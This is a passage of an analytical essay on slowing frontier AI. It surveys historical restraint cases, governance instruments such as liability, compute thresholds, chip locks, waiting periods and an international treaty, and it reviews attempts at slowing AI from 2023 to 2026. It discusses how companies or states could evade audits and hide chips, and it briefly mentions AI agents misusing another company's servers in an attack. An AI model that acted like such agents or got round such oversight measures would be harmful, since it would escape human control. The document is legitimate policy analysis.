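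Some of the 38 had spent years working towards mirror life themselves. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders then refused to pay for such work, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. No formal moratorium existed by February 2026.

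The scientists stopped before anyone had built a mirror cell, and advocates of slowing AI want developers to do the same with dangerous systems. But the scientists gave up very little by stopping. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) found that the United States had awarded nearly $4 million for mirror-cell research in 2019. Creating a mirror cell within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion over about 13 years. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists could make useful mirror-image drugs without a living mirror cell. Useful and dangerous abilities are much harder to separate in AI.

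Even here, scientists disagree about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble mirror proteins, could help manufacturers make drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, argues for drawing the line well before the final dangerous step, so that crossing it slightly would do less harm. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger altogether. He says some animals have reacted strongly to short mirror proteins and several common antibiotics should still work.

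Researchers can test some of these claims without making a mirror organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. An early halt is therefore more attractive for mirror organisms than it was for AI in 2023, when, according to Amodei, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to promise not to build mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. They reason that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. A country that won this race would endanger itself as much as its rivals. This resembles the racing model in which the potential disaster is so bad that even a selfish state pauses, regardless of what its rival does. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence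 will not see the AI race this way.

Monitoring is improving a little. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. But detecting the organism is much less useful than finding a laboratory before it creates one.

### When restraint costs lives

Restrictions on genetically modified crops are the usual example of caution that did more harm than good. Sandberg says bans and limits in places such as the European Union have strongly held back the crops' development. The best-known loss came from the delay of golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to poor children. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. That equals the deaths of roughly 23,000 young children,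 if each lost 60 years.

In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed the usual view that opponents were the main cause of golden rice's delay. They argued that breeders had not yet produced a version that yielded as well as ordinary varieties. If they are right, much of the loss would have happened without the opposition. Even so, it is hard to see what benefit the strictest rules had. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators examined precisely engineered plants more closely than conventionally bred ones, which were likely to contain unknown genetic changes.

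The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines may have done more harm. Regulators imposed it after three children in an earlier trial developed rheumatic fever. Grace puts deaths from strep A at 500,000 a year, so a vaccine that prevented a tenth of them would save 50,000 lives for each year it arrived sooner. But nearly two decades after the ban ended, nobody had brought a strep A vaccine to market, so the science was evidently difficult too.

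In both cases, regulators kept strict rules for decades to guard against harm that would probably have been limited and correctable. The NIH avoided this with recombinant DNA by planning from the start to amend its rules.

### Speeding up protection without restraint

Covid vaccines are the best recent example of what acceleration alone can do. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The American government had paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials finished, accepting that some of the money might be wasted. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year.

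Several companies could make a vaccine, and the world needed only a few of them to succeed. They stood to profit from protecting people, so the effort didn't depend on enforcing a ban or inspecting rivals' laboratories. This is close to the ideal that Sandberg and Buterin describe.

But the vaccines took 11 months, mostly for testing and manufacture, and more than a million people died in that time. Governments slowed the spread of the disease in the meantime by closing schools and workplaces, though this did not restrain a technology. Even if a defence against dangerous AI arrived as quickly, AI would probably improve a great deal in those 11 months.

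### How AI compares

| Technology | What builders stood to gain | Who could build it | How visible violations were | Whether the military had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Little money at first, a large industry later | Many laboratories | Fairly visible to colleagues and funders | No, organisers left weapons out |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Military power of uncertain value | Many states | Barely visible, with no inspections | Yes, but only on paper |
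| Nuclear weapons, since 1970 | Great military power | A few dozen states at most | Tests visible, secret enrichment less so | Five states exempt |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Little so far | Many laboratories | Often invisible until a birth | No important military use |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Very little | Nobody yet | Hard to see | No binding rule yet |
| Genetically modified crops | Large profits | Companies and public institutes | Easy to detect by testing seeds | No important military use |
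| The most capable AI | Enormous profits and military power | A few companies now, many more within months | Data centres visible, algorithms and internal use much less so | Probably exempt |

Profit seems to be the biggest reason AI would be harder to slow than earlier technologies. No group of scientists in these cases gave up anything comparable to the revenue of a leading AI company. AI companies also fund their own research, so governments can't stop them by withdrawing grants, as the NIH could with researchers in 1976.

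Training the best AI models takes scarce chips and large data centers, which limits how many developers can do it. Governments could control these resources somewhat as they control nuclear materials. Finished models and algorithms are more like encryption software. The United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, Sandberg writes, because people could easily move code across borders. A slowdown would therefore have to take effect mostly before developers release their models.

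Another encouraging observation from Sandberg is that bans affect research and business more than criminals, because researchers want funding and prestige and companies fear lawsuits. The leading AI companies would find it hard to continue banned work in secret because they need investors, customers and well-known staff, though a military laboratory would find it much easier.

There is also less time to act on AI than there was for any of these technologies. The NIH rules came two years after Berg's letter, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bombs. If the recent pace continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

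### How far the cases can be trusted

These histories refute the claim that people always build a valuable technology as soon as they can. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though many had thought them inevitable. But we can't infer from these histories how often restraint works. Maas, who studies the subject, has listed about 160 possible cases, many of which still need proper analysis. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) explains that AI Impacts chose its case studies by looking for people who had a strong incentive to use a technology but hesitated. That method leaves out the many times when nobody hesitated.

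A technical failure can also look like restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago, but poor batteries may explain that better than a deliberate choice. Sandberg counts the 1977 convention against using weather modification as a weapon among the more successful bans, but nobody has managed to make weather modification militarily useful.

Secret violations also make past restraint look more successful than it was. In 1988, a year before a Soviet defector told Britain about his country's secret program, a historian might reasonably have listed biological weapons as a technology that the superpowers had given up.

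## Policy instruments and what each would slow

Past attempts to restrain a technology often succeeded or failed because of their design. The NIH could withdraw grants from biologists who ignored its rules, while the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. Proposals for AI range from paying for vaccines to inspecting every large data centre in the world. They differ in what they would slow and how long governments would need to set them up. Even a good instrument would be of little use if it took five years to set up and AGI arrived in three.

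### Paying for protective work

Governments can speed up protective work, mostly by funding it, without restricting AI development. A research grant pays for effort in advance, so the funder takes the risk that nothing useful comes of it. Grants suit work that has no obvious customer, such as alignment research, and can start within months because the agencies that award them already exist. A prize pays only for a result, which the funder must be able to describe beforehand. That is easy for a cheap sensor that detects a virus in indoor air, but very hard for a method of aligning superintelligence.

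In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. Suppose a vaccine against a possible pandemic would cost $500 million to develop and has a 25 per cent chance of working. A company would need to earn at least $2 billion from a success to break even, and if no pandemic comes, it may have no customers. A promise to buy enough doses guarantees that revenue if the vaccine works and costs the government nothing if it fails. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, and the first poor countries began using them in 2010. Those vaccines were already well advanced when the money was promised, so most purchase commitments would probably take longer than three years to produce a vaccine in use.

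Some of the most useful protective work will never have a product to sell. In *d/acc*, Buterin wanted to fund such projects without a central planner choosing them. Two of the three methods he described are quadratic funding and retroactive funding. Quadratic funding adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the sum, and a matching fund pays the difference between the result and the donations. A project gets $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. Buterin admits that this soon became a popularity contest, in which visible applications did well and the obscure components they relied on got nothing. Retroactive funding lets a small panel of experts reward work that has already proved useful, which gives the panel's friends an advantage.

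His latest method, deep funding, asks jurors only to compare two projects at a time, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one well-known study, people said they would pay about $80 to save birds, whether it was 2,000 birds or 200,000. Competing AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the estimates from the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. This might be a good way to fund the volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose work is valuable but almost invisible. Paying for more maintainers would help clear the backlog of unpatched flaws, but new maintainers would still need time to learn the code.

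Governments can also speed up beneficial tools by removing obstacles. Amodei pointed out in June 2026 that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He wanted regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dosage, and for trials that need fewer patients in the control group. Even if such reforms halved that time, a drug that entered the process today would reach patients in about 2030.

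None of these measures slows dangerous AI. They can fail if a defence, such as air filters in every school, takes longer to install than dangerous AI takes to arrive. Apart from that, the worst likely outcome is wasted money, so even people who disagree about slowing AI can usually support them.

### Making somebody pay for the harm

A legislature can decide who pays for harm caused by AI without predicting which AI will be dangerous. Buterin favoured liability for this reason, and *d/acc* considers four groups that could be held liable.

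Buterin thought making users liable would create the best incentives, because users decide how to use an AI. Someone who had to pay for the damage would prefer a tool that checks back with its owner over an agent that acts alone for days. This would reduce demand for highly autonomous systems without restricting research. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, though, and some are anonymous. He replied that the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to be worth suing, and would insist on safer products.

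Developers and the companies that run their models as a service have more money than users and more influence over a model's safety. Making them liable might delay a release while they tested the model more thoroughly. Liability works less well for open-weight models, whose developers can't control what people do with the copies. Buterin suggested a sort of tax on control, under which anyone who keeps control of a model must use part of that control to prevent harm. But a developer could avoid the tax by publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

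His most original suggestion was to charge the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks on its way to causing a catastrophe. This would give every hospital, bank and laboratory a reason to secure its computers, so it would speed up protection without slowing AI development. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have had to pay for part of the damage that OpenAI's agents did with its servers in the July 2026 attack. That seems fair for passwords left exposed on the internet, but harsh for flaws that nobody had known about. Owners also can't install a patch that no maintainer has written, although the threat of a lawsuit might persuade them to pay for one.

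Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a developer can lose no more than it owns and no one could sue if AI killed everyone. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would therefore reject a $10 billion precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the expected benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

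Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. He accepts that liability isn't enough alone and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also calls liability vital but insufficient by itself, because the incentives are misaligned.

Courts can already apply ordinary negligence law to AI, and a legislature could clarify it within a year or two. A contested case can take several years more, so if AGI comes in three years, most of the law's effect will have to come from companies acting before a judge rules. Companies do respond to the prospect of a lawsuit, particularly if they need insurance.

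### Rules triggered by cost or compute

A regulator who wants to act before harm happens has to decide which models to examine. Training cost and compute are convenient tests because a developer knows both in advance, and more of either has usually meant a more capable model.

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of them that cost over $10 million to adapt. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage, such as from an attack on infrastructure. The bill would have delayed dangerous releases, left smaller models alone and done little to slow research inside companies. Legislators passed it in August 2024, less than seven months after its introduction.

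Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Many opponents had called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Vitalik Buterin disagreed, because even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below the bill's threshold, but he criticised the bill as "overfitted to the present-day situation". DeepSeek's cheap model soon seemed to support his criticism.

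Much stronger evidence for his complaint appeared in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said the same and added that outsiders usually overestimate the figure. McCandlish also said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many had used far fewer operations. The total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶.

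If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have exempted most of the Claude models of 2026. A state agency could have revised the threshold, but only from 2027. California's later law, SB 53, uses the same threshold.

A fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year. Carlsmith cited a rate at which better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. At that rate, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations would require about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. An agency could lower the threshold to match, but it would then cover more and more small developers whose models were nowhere near the frontier. Amodei's June proposal also relied on a compute threshold. Models above it would undergo outside tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a release, as aviation regulators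 can ground an aircraft. After Kaplan's disclosure, it is hard to see how testers could identify which models to examine from a compute threshold alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring models more directly. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it falls as models improve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without changing the loss.

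### Capping the share of compute for research

A regulator could instead limit what a company does with all its computers. Single training runs take less compute than people thought, but Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research because researchers also need it for experiments.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips perform, and that auditors check the logs and publish the share of compute that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20, and 51 per cent of compute then serves customers. Capping the share would slow research at the company without restricting its products or safety work.

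A company's total compute keeps growing, though. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the leading country, then after about ten months 20 per cent of it will equal the original 66 per cent. A lasting slowdown would need either a cap on research's share that tightened every few months or a fixed cap on the amount of research computing.

Companies could also disguise research as other work. Dean and Larsen say their basic audit is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one that reported using 20 per cent for research might really be using 26, nearly a third more. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. For example, serving customers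 produces data that improves later models, so an auditor would have to decide how much of that work was research.

Some of the record-keeping already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic has released its own figures. If other companies did the same, auditors could probably start work within a year of a law passing, although they would still be learning the job.

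### Chips that need permission to run

Buterin's fallback, a "soft pause", would temporarily cut the world's compute by 90 to 99 per cent. To make this possible, manufacturers would build a trusted component into every industrial AI chip, but not into consumer hardware. Each chip would need three signatures a week to keep running, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any body withheld its signature, every chip with the component would stop within about a week.

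The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could approve one country's chips and refuse another's. Buterin also liked that the lock would do developers little harm until somebody used it. But of all these instruments, it discriminates least between dangerous AI and protection against it. Using it would stop almost everything except on consumer machines and industrial chips without the lock. It would halt training, but also the AI that finds software flaws, screens orders for dangerous genetic material and helps doctors.

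It might also cause accidental halts. If each of the three bodies has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in a given week, because of a cyberattack or a political quarrel, the chance of at least one unplanned halt in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would nearly eliminate that danger, but two bodies would then have to agree to a halt.

The main difficulty is how long the lock would take to have a substantial effect. Chips already in data centres don't have it. If only new chips carry the lock and the world's stock of AI computing multiplies by *g* each year, the unlocked share after *t* years is 1/*g*ᵗ. A growth rate of 2.5 times a year is only an assumption, and Gan uses a rate of four times for the leading country.

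| Yearly growth in the stock | Unlocked after one year | Unlocked after two years | Falls below 10% after | Falls below 1% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 4 times | 25% | 6% | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

These times start when locked chips first leave the factory. If designing and testing the lock took 18 months, a 90 per cent cut would be possible four years after the decision at the middle growth rate, and a little over three years after it at the fastest. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that in November 2026 Buterin came out in favour of slowing the race to build data centres. That would hold down total compute, but the slower growth would also delay the day when locked chips made up most of it.

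The percentages also make the scheme look more effective than it is. When unlocked chips are a tenth of the stock, the stock has grown tenfold, so that tenth equals all the computing power the world had when the lock was introduced. Unless old chips wear out, a lock on new chips can never reduce computing power below that level. If locked chips first shipped in the middle of 2028, activating the lock would return the world to the computing power of mid-2028. Developers would already have used that much computing power to train models much stronger than today's, and those models would still exist.

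Kaplan's disclosure makes this worse. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. About 32,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and the world already has many times that number. A soft pause would still slow research by limiting how many experiments and AI agents could run at once. But it would not stop a determined owner of unlocked chips from training one more model like most of the Claude models of 2026.

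Governments could shorten the wait by fitting locks to existing chips, but they would have to find the chips first, and owners could refuse to install the locks.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In late November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises the five principles behind it. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed firms would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as employees, much as supervisors do at large banks. A waiting period would limit how quickly AI could improve AI. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability unless its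 safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas and the easiest to enforce. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable for 60 to 90 days after training it, and an agency could lengthen that period substantially. Amodei aimed to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without anyone intervening or understanding what happened. Customers could still use the new model, and safety researchers presumably could too, as they can under Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait.

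The delay is shorter than the wait because the old model keeps working on research in the meantime. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as with people alone, and three times as fast with the new one. In a 75-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 150 days of unaided research when it could have done 225. With the new model, it needs another 25 days to make up the difference. In general, if the old and new models speed research up by factors of *a* and *b*, a wait of *L* days delays research by *L*(1 − *a*/*b*) days. The rule has the most effect when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is when people most need time to examine the new one.

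Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. His estimate assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He called the rule a good first step but wanted a longer waiting period. Häggström made a simpler calculation for Anthropic's 14-day version. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and nothing else progresses during the waits, the delay would total 84 days. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the legal version, which is an upper limit because research would in fact continue.

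Companies could weaken the rule by improving their models in small steps. If only a gain of 10 per cent counted as significant, eight successive gains of 9 per cent would nearly double a model's ability without triggering the wait. A workable law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, not its immediate predecessor. The regulator would also have to separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, though the same research often does both.

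The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel reasons that public release is risky, but less so than using a model to build its successor, so a company that isn't confident enough to take the smaller risk shouldn't take the larger one. The amendment would also prevent companies from keeping private models that are far ahead of anything outsiders have seen. But it would push companies to release dangerous models sooner. Under Patel's rule, each month that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start would have delayed the company's research by a month.

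A waiting period in one country also gives its rivals time, which is why a similar rule raised total risk in Gan's model when the other country kept racing. Amodei wants tighter chip export controls alongside the law to preserve the American lead.

Mowshowitz objects more to the assumption behind the plan than to its details. He thinks Anthropic's strategy is justified only if good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by leading it, but Mowshowitz considers even its own standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its lead makes others race faster. He supports the demand that federal law set a minimum that states may exceed. If he is right about the standards, a delay of a few months would help only if it led to something stronger.

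Lifland supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, but disagrees with Amodei about blocking models that lack matching safety gains, and prefers a cap on research compute. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so decisions about individual models will involve disputed judgements, whereas an auditor can count hours of computing. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks for everyone else.

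### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most complete plan for slowing AI is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

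The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller projects would be unrestricted. The upper limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

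To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Governments would trace sales, require owners to register, watch for unusual electricity use, reward whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one. The cap would therefore be quite good at preventing forbidden training, but an owner who stayed under it could still secretly do a fair amount of the training that requires approval.

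Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first because the technology for checking remotely is immature. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually allow fewer inspections and more uses. They reject monitoring only new chips because the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's stock. The same objection applies to a soft pause that locks only new chips.

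The treaty also restricts research, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing. If such gains continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. They would rather watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the research, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Developers of medium-sized models could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden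 work.

Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for any agreement of this kind. As backslashN notes, publishing better algorithms was supposed to be safe under Plan A because inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If a country had five million H100s and inspectors missed 1.5 per cent, the hidden 75,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. The stricter treaty is less exposed because it would stop algorithms from improving and have inspectors look for much smaller groups of chips. But existing algorithms are good enough to make a hidden project dangerous, and the chips it would need are becoming easier to hide.

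Even the treaty's designers say the political will for it doesn't exist. They propose working up to it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and openness between governments. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and the concentration of power. Members could impose sanctions on a country that broke the rules and, if sanctions failed, disrupt its projects. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also concede that leaders could eventually have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty.

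### Who would hold the power to slow AI

Any authority able to stop AI could abuse that power by closing a political opponent's company, keeping the best systems for itself or using inspections to spy on researchers. The danger is greatest where officials can choose whom to stop, because they can then punish critics. Amodei would therefore limit a government's power to block individual models to specified risks and require a fixed procedure. Buterin's soft pause is much harder to use selectively because it stops everyone or no one, although a body whose signature everyone needs could still demand favours in return for signing.

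Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is decades away, people will have accepted the surveillance and avoided little harm. The treaty would also, at least at first, put the United States and China in charge of a council that decided for everyone else.

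Buterin has grown more worried about power concentrating among the people trying to make AI safe. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* describes his criticism of Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would gain a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks such companies would come to distrust one another. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he wants open access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. He has also suggested splitting a model's weights, presumably so that no single organisation holds them all. Some of this conflicts with slowing, because nobody can pause an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Open access to moderately capable models would be compatible with a strict limit on the strongest,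 but only while the two remain far apart in capability.

Buterin expected a military exemption, which would undermine most of these instruments. Soldiers and their contractors are rarely liable for what they do in secret, and a law on testing or waiting periods would probably not apply to them. The soft pause would restrain armies better, provided that they buy their chips from the same few factories and can't order a version without the lock. A treaty can cover military work only if each side lets the other's inspectors into secret sites. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, which would make an early agreement easier to verify than a later one.

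Rules can also protect the companies that help to write them, a suspicion Karpf raised about Anthropic. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Compute thresholds were partly meant to spare small developers such costs. Scientific American reports that some sceptics regard Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

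The suspicion that these policies favor incumbents is reasonable, but it fits some instruments better than others. A ceiling on ability keeps the leader in front because nobody may exceed the ceiling. A waiting period slows the leader more than a follower because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Equal caps on the share of compute that companies use for research roughly preserve the existing order. A regulator worried about favoring incumbents could therefore choose the waiting period and put the testing costs on the largest companies.

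### What could be ready in three years

National laws usually take years, though a frightening accident might make them come much faster. Leicht expects American politicians to try to control the pace of AI soon, with or without an agreement with China. If nobody has prepared a careful policy by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, banning new models or ordering companies to use all their computers to serve customers.

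Leicht also argues that people who favour rapid progress should want pacing, since a modest limit now might prevent a harsh crackdown later. This argument is reasonable for the less drastic instruments, most of which legislators could repeal within a year or two if the danger proved smaller than expected. The ranking below runs from the most to the least likely to be working within three years. The set-up times are rough estimates and assume that no disaster speeds up the political process.

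| Instrument | What it would slow | What it would miss | Set-up time | Working within three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, prizes, purchase commitments and public-goods funding | Nothing | Defences that take years to install | Months | Yes |
| Liability for users, deployers and developers | Careless releases and some autonomous products | Militaries, and harm too large for anyone to pay for | One to two years, with court rulings later | Yes, mostly through fear of lawsuits |
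| Liability for owners of hijacked equipment | Nothing | Flaws that nobody has patched | One to two years | Probably |
| Testing and power to block models | Dangerous releases and some internal use | Models below the threshold, and dangers that tests don't reveal | One to three years | Probably |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Research by the newest models | Research by older models, and rivals abroad | One to three years | Probably |
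| Audited cap on research compute | Research at the leading companies | Disguised research, and growth in total compute | Two to three years | Possibly |
| Soft pause on new chips | Nearly all large-scale AI, including defensive uses | Every chip made before the lock | About four years for a 90% cut | Probably not |
| Treaty limiting training and research | All progress towards superintelligence | Hidden chips and countries outside the treaty | Several years after the United States and China decide they want it | Very unlikely |

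## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, people have tried to slow AI with open letters, a government order, a plan from the head of a leading company, a voluntary accord and several laws. The order had the most obvious effect, because it cut users off from two of the most capable models, but it lasted only 19 days. No government has yet adopted stronger measures, such as a waiting period or a cap on research compute.

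### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

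None of the leading developers paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic and Meta both released new models in July. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it released its first model in November. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but by November OpenAI was working on that model.

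Even so, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months. Training one took that long anyway, and Google didn't unveil Gemini until December, so release dates alone would make the letter look more successful than it was. A company that wanted to comply would also have had trouble, because the letter included no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody could check what rivals were training.

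The letter may have affected the politics of AI more than the pace of its development. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in November 28 countries discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in Britain. All this might have happened without the letter, because of ChatGPT's sudden popularity.

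The institute went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The ban had support from people who agree on little else, but the signatories hadn't proposed anyone to enforce it. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed, and two weeks later Microsoft announced a team to build superintelligence that it promised to keep under human control.

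### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could act much faster than the letter-writers. President Trump signed an executive order that month for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

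So a government can stop a leading developer from selling a model, possibly without a new law or treaty. It is less clear that the government slowed AI development. Taking a model away from customers does not by itself stop the developer from using it for research, and if Anthropic's researchers kept working with the two models, the next generation may have arrived no later. A 30-day examination before release has the same weakness. It delays public access, but it can also lengthen how long a company has a stronger model than anyone outside it.

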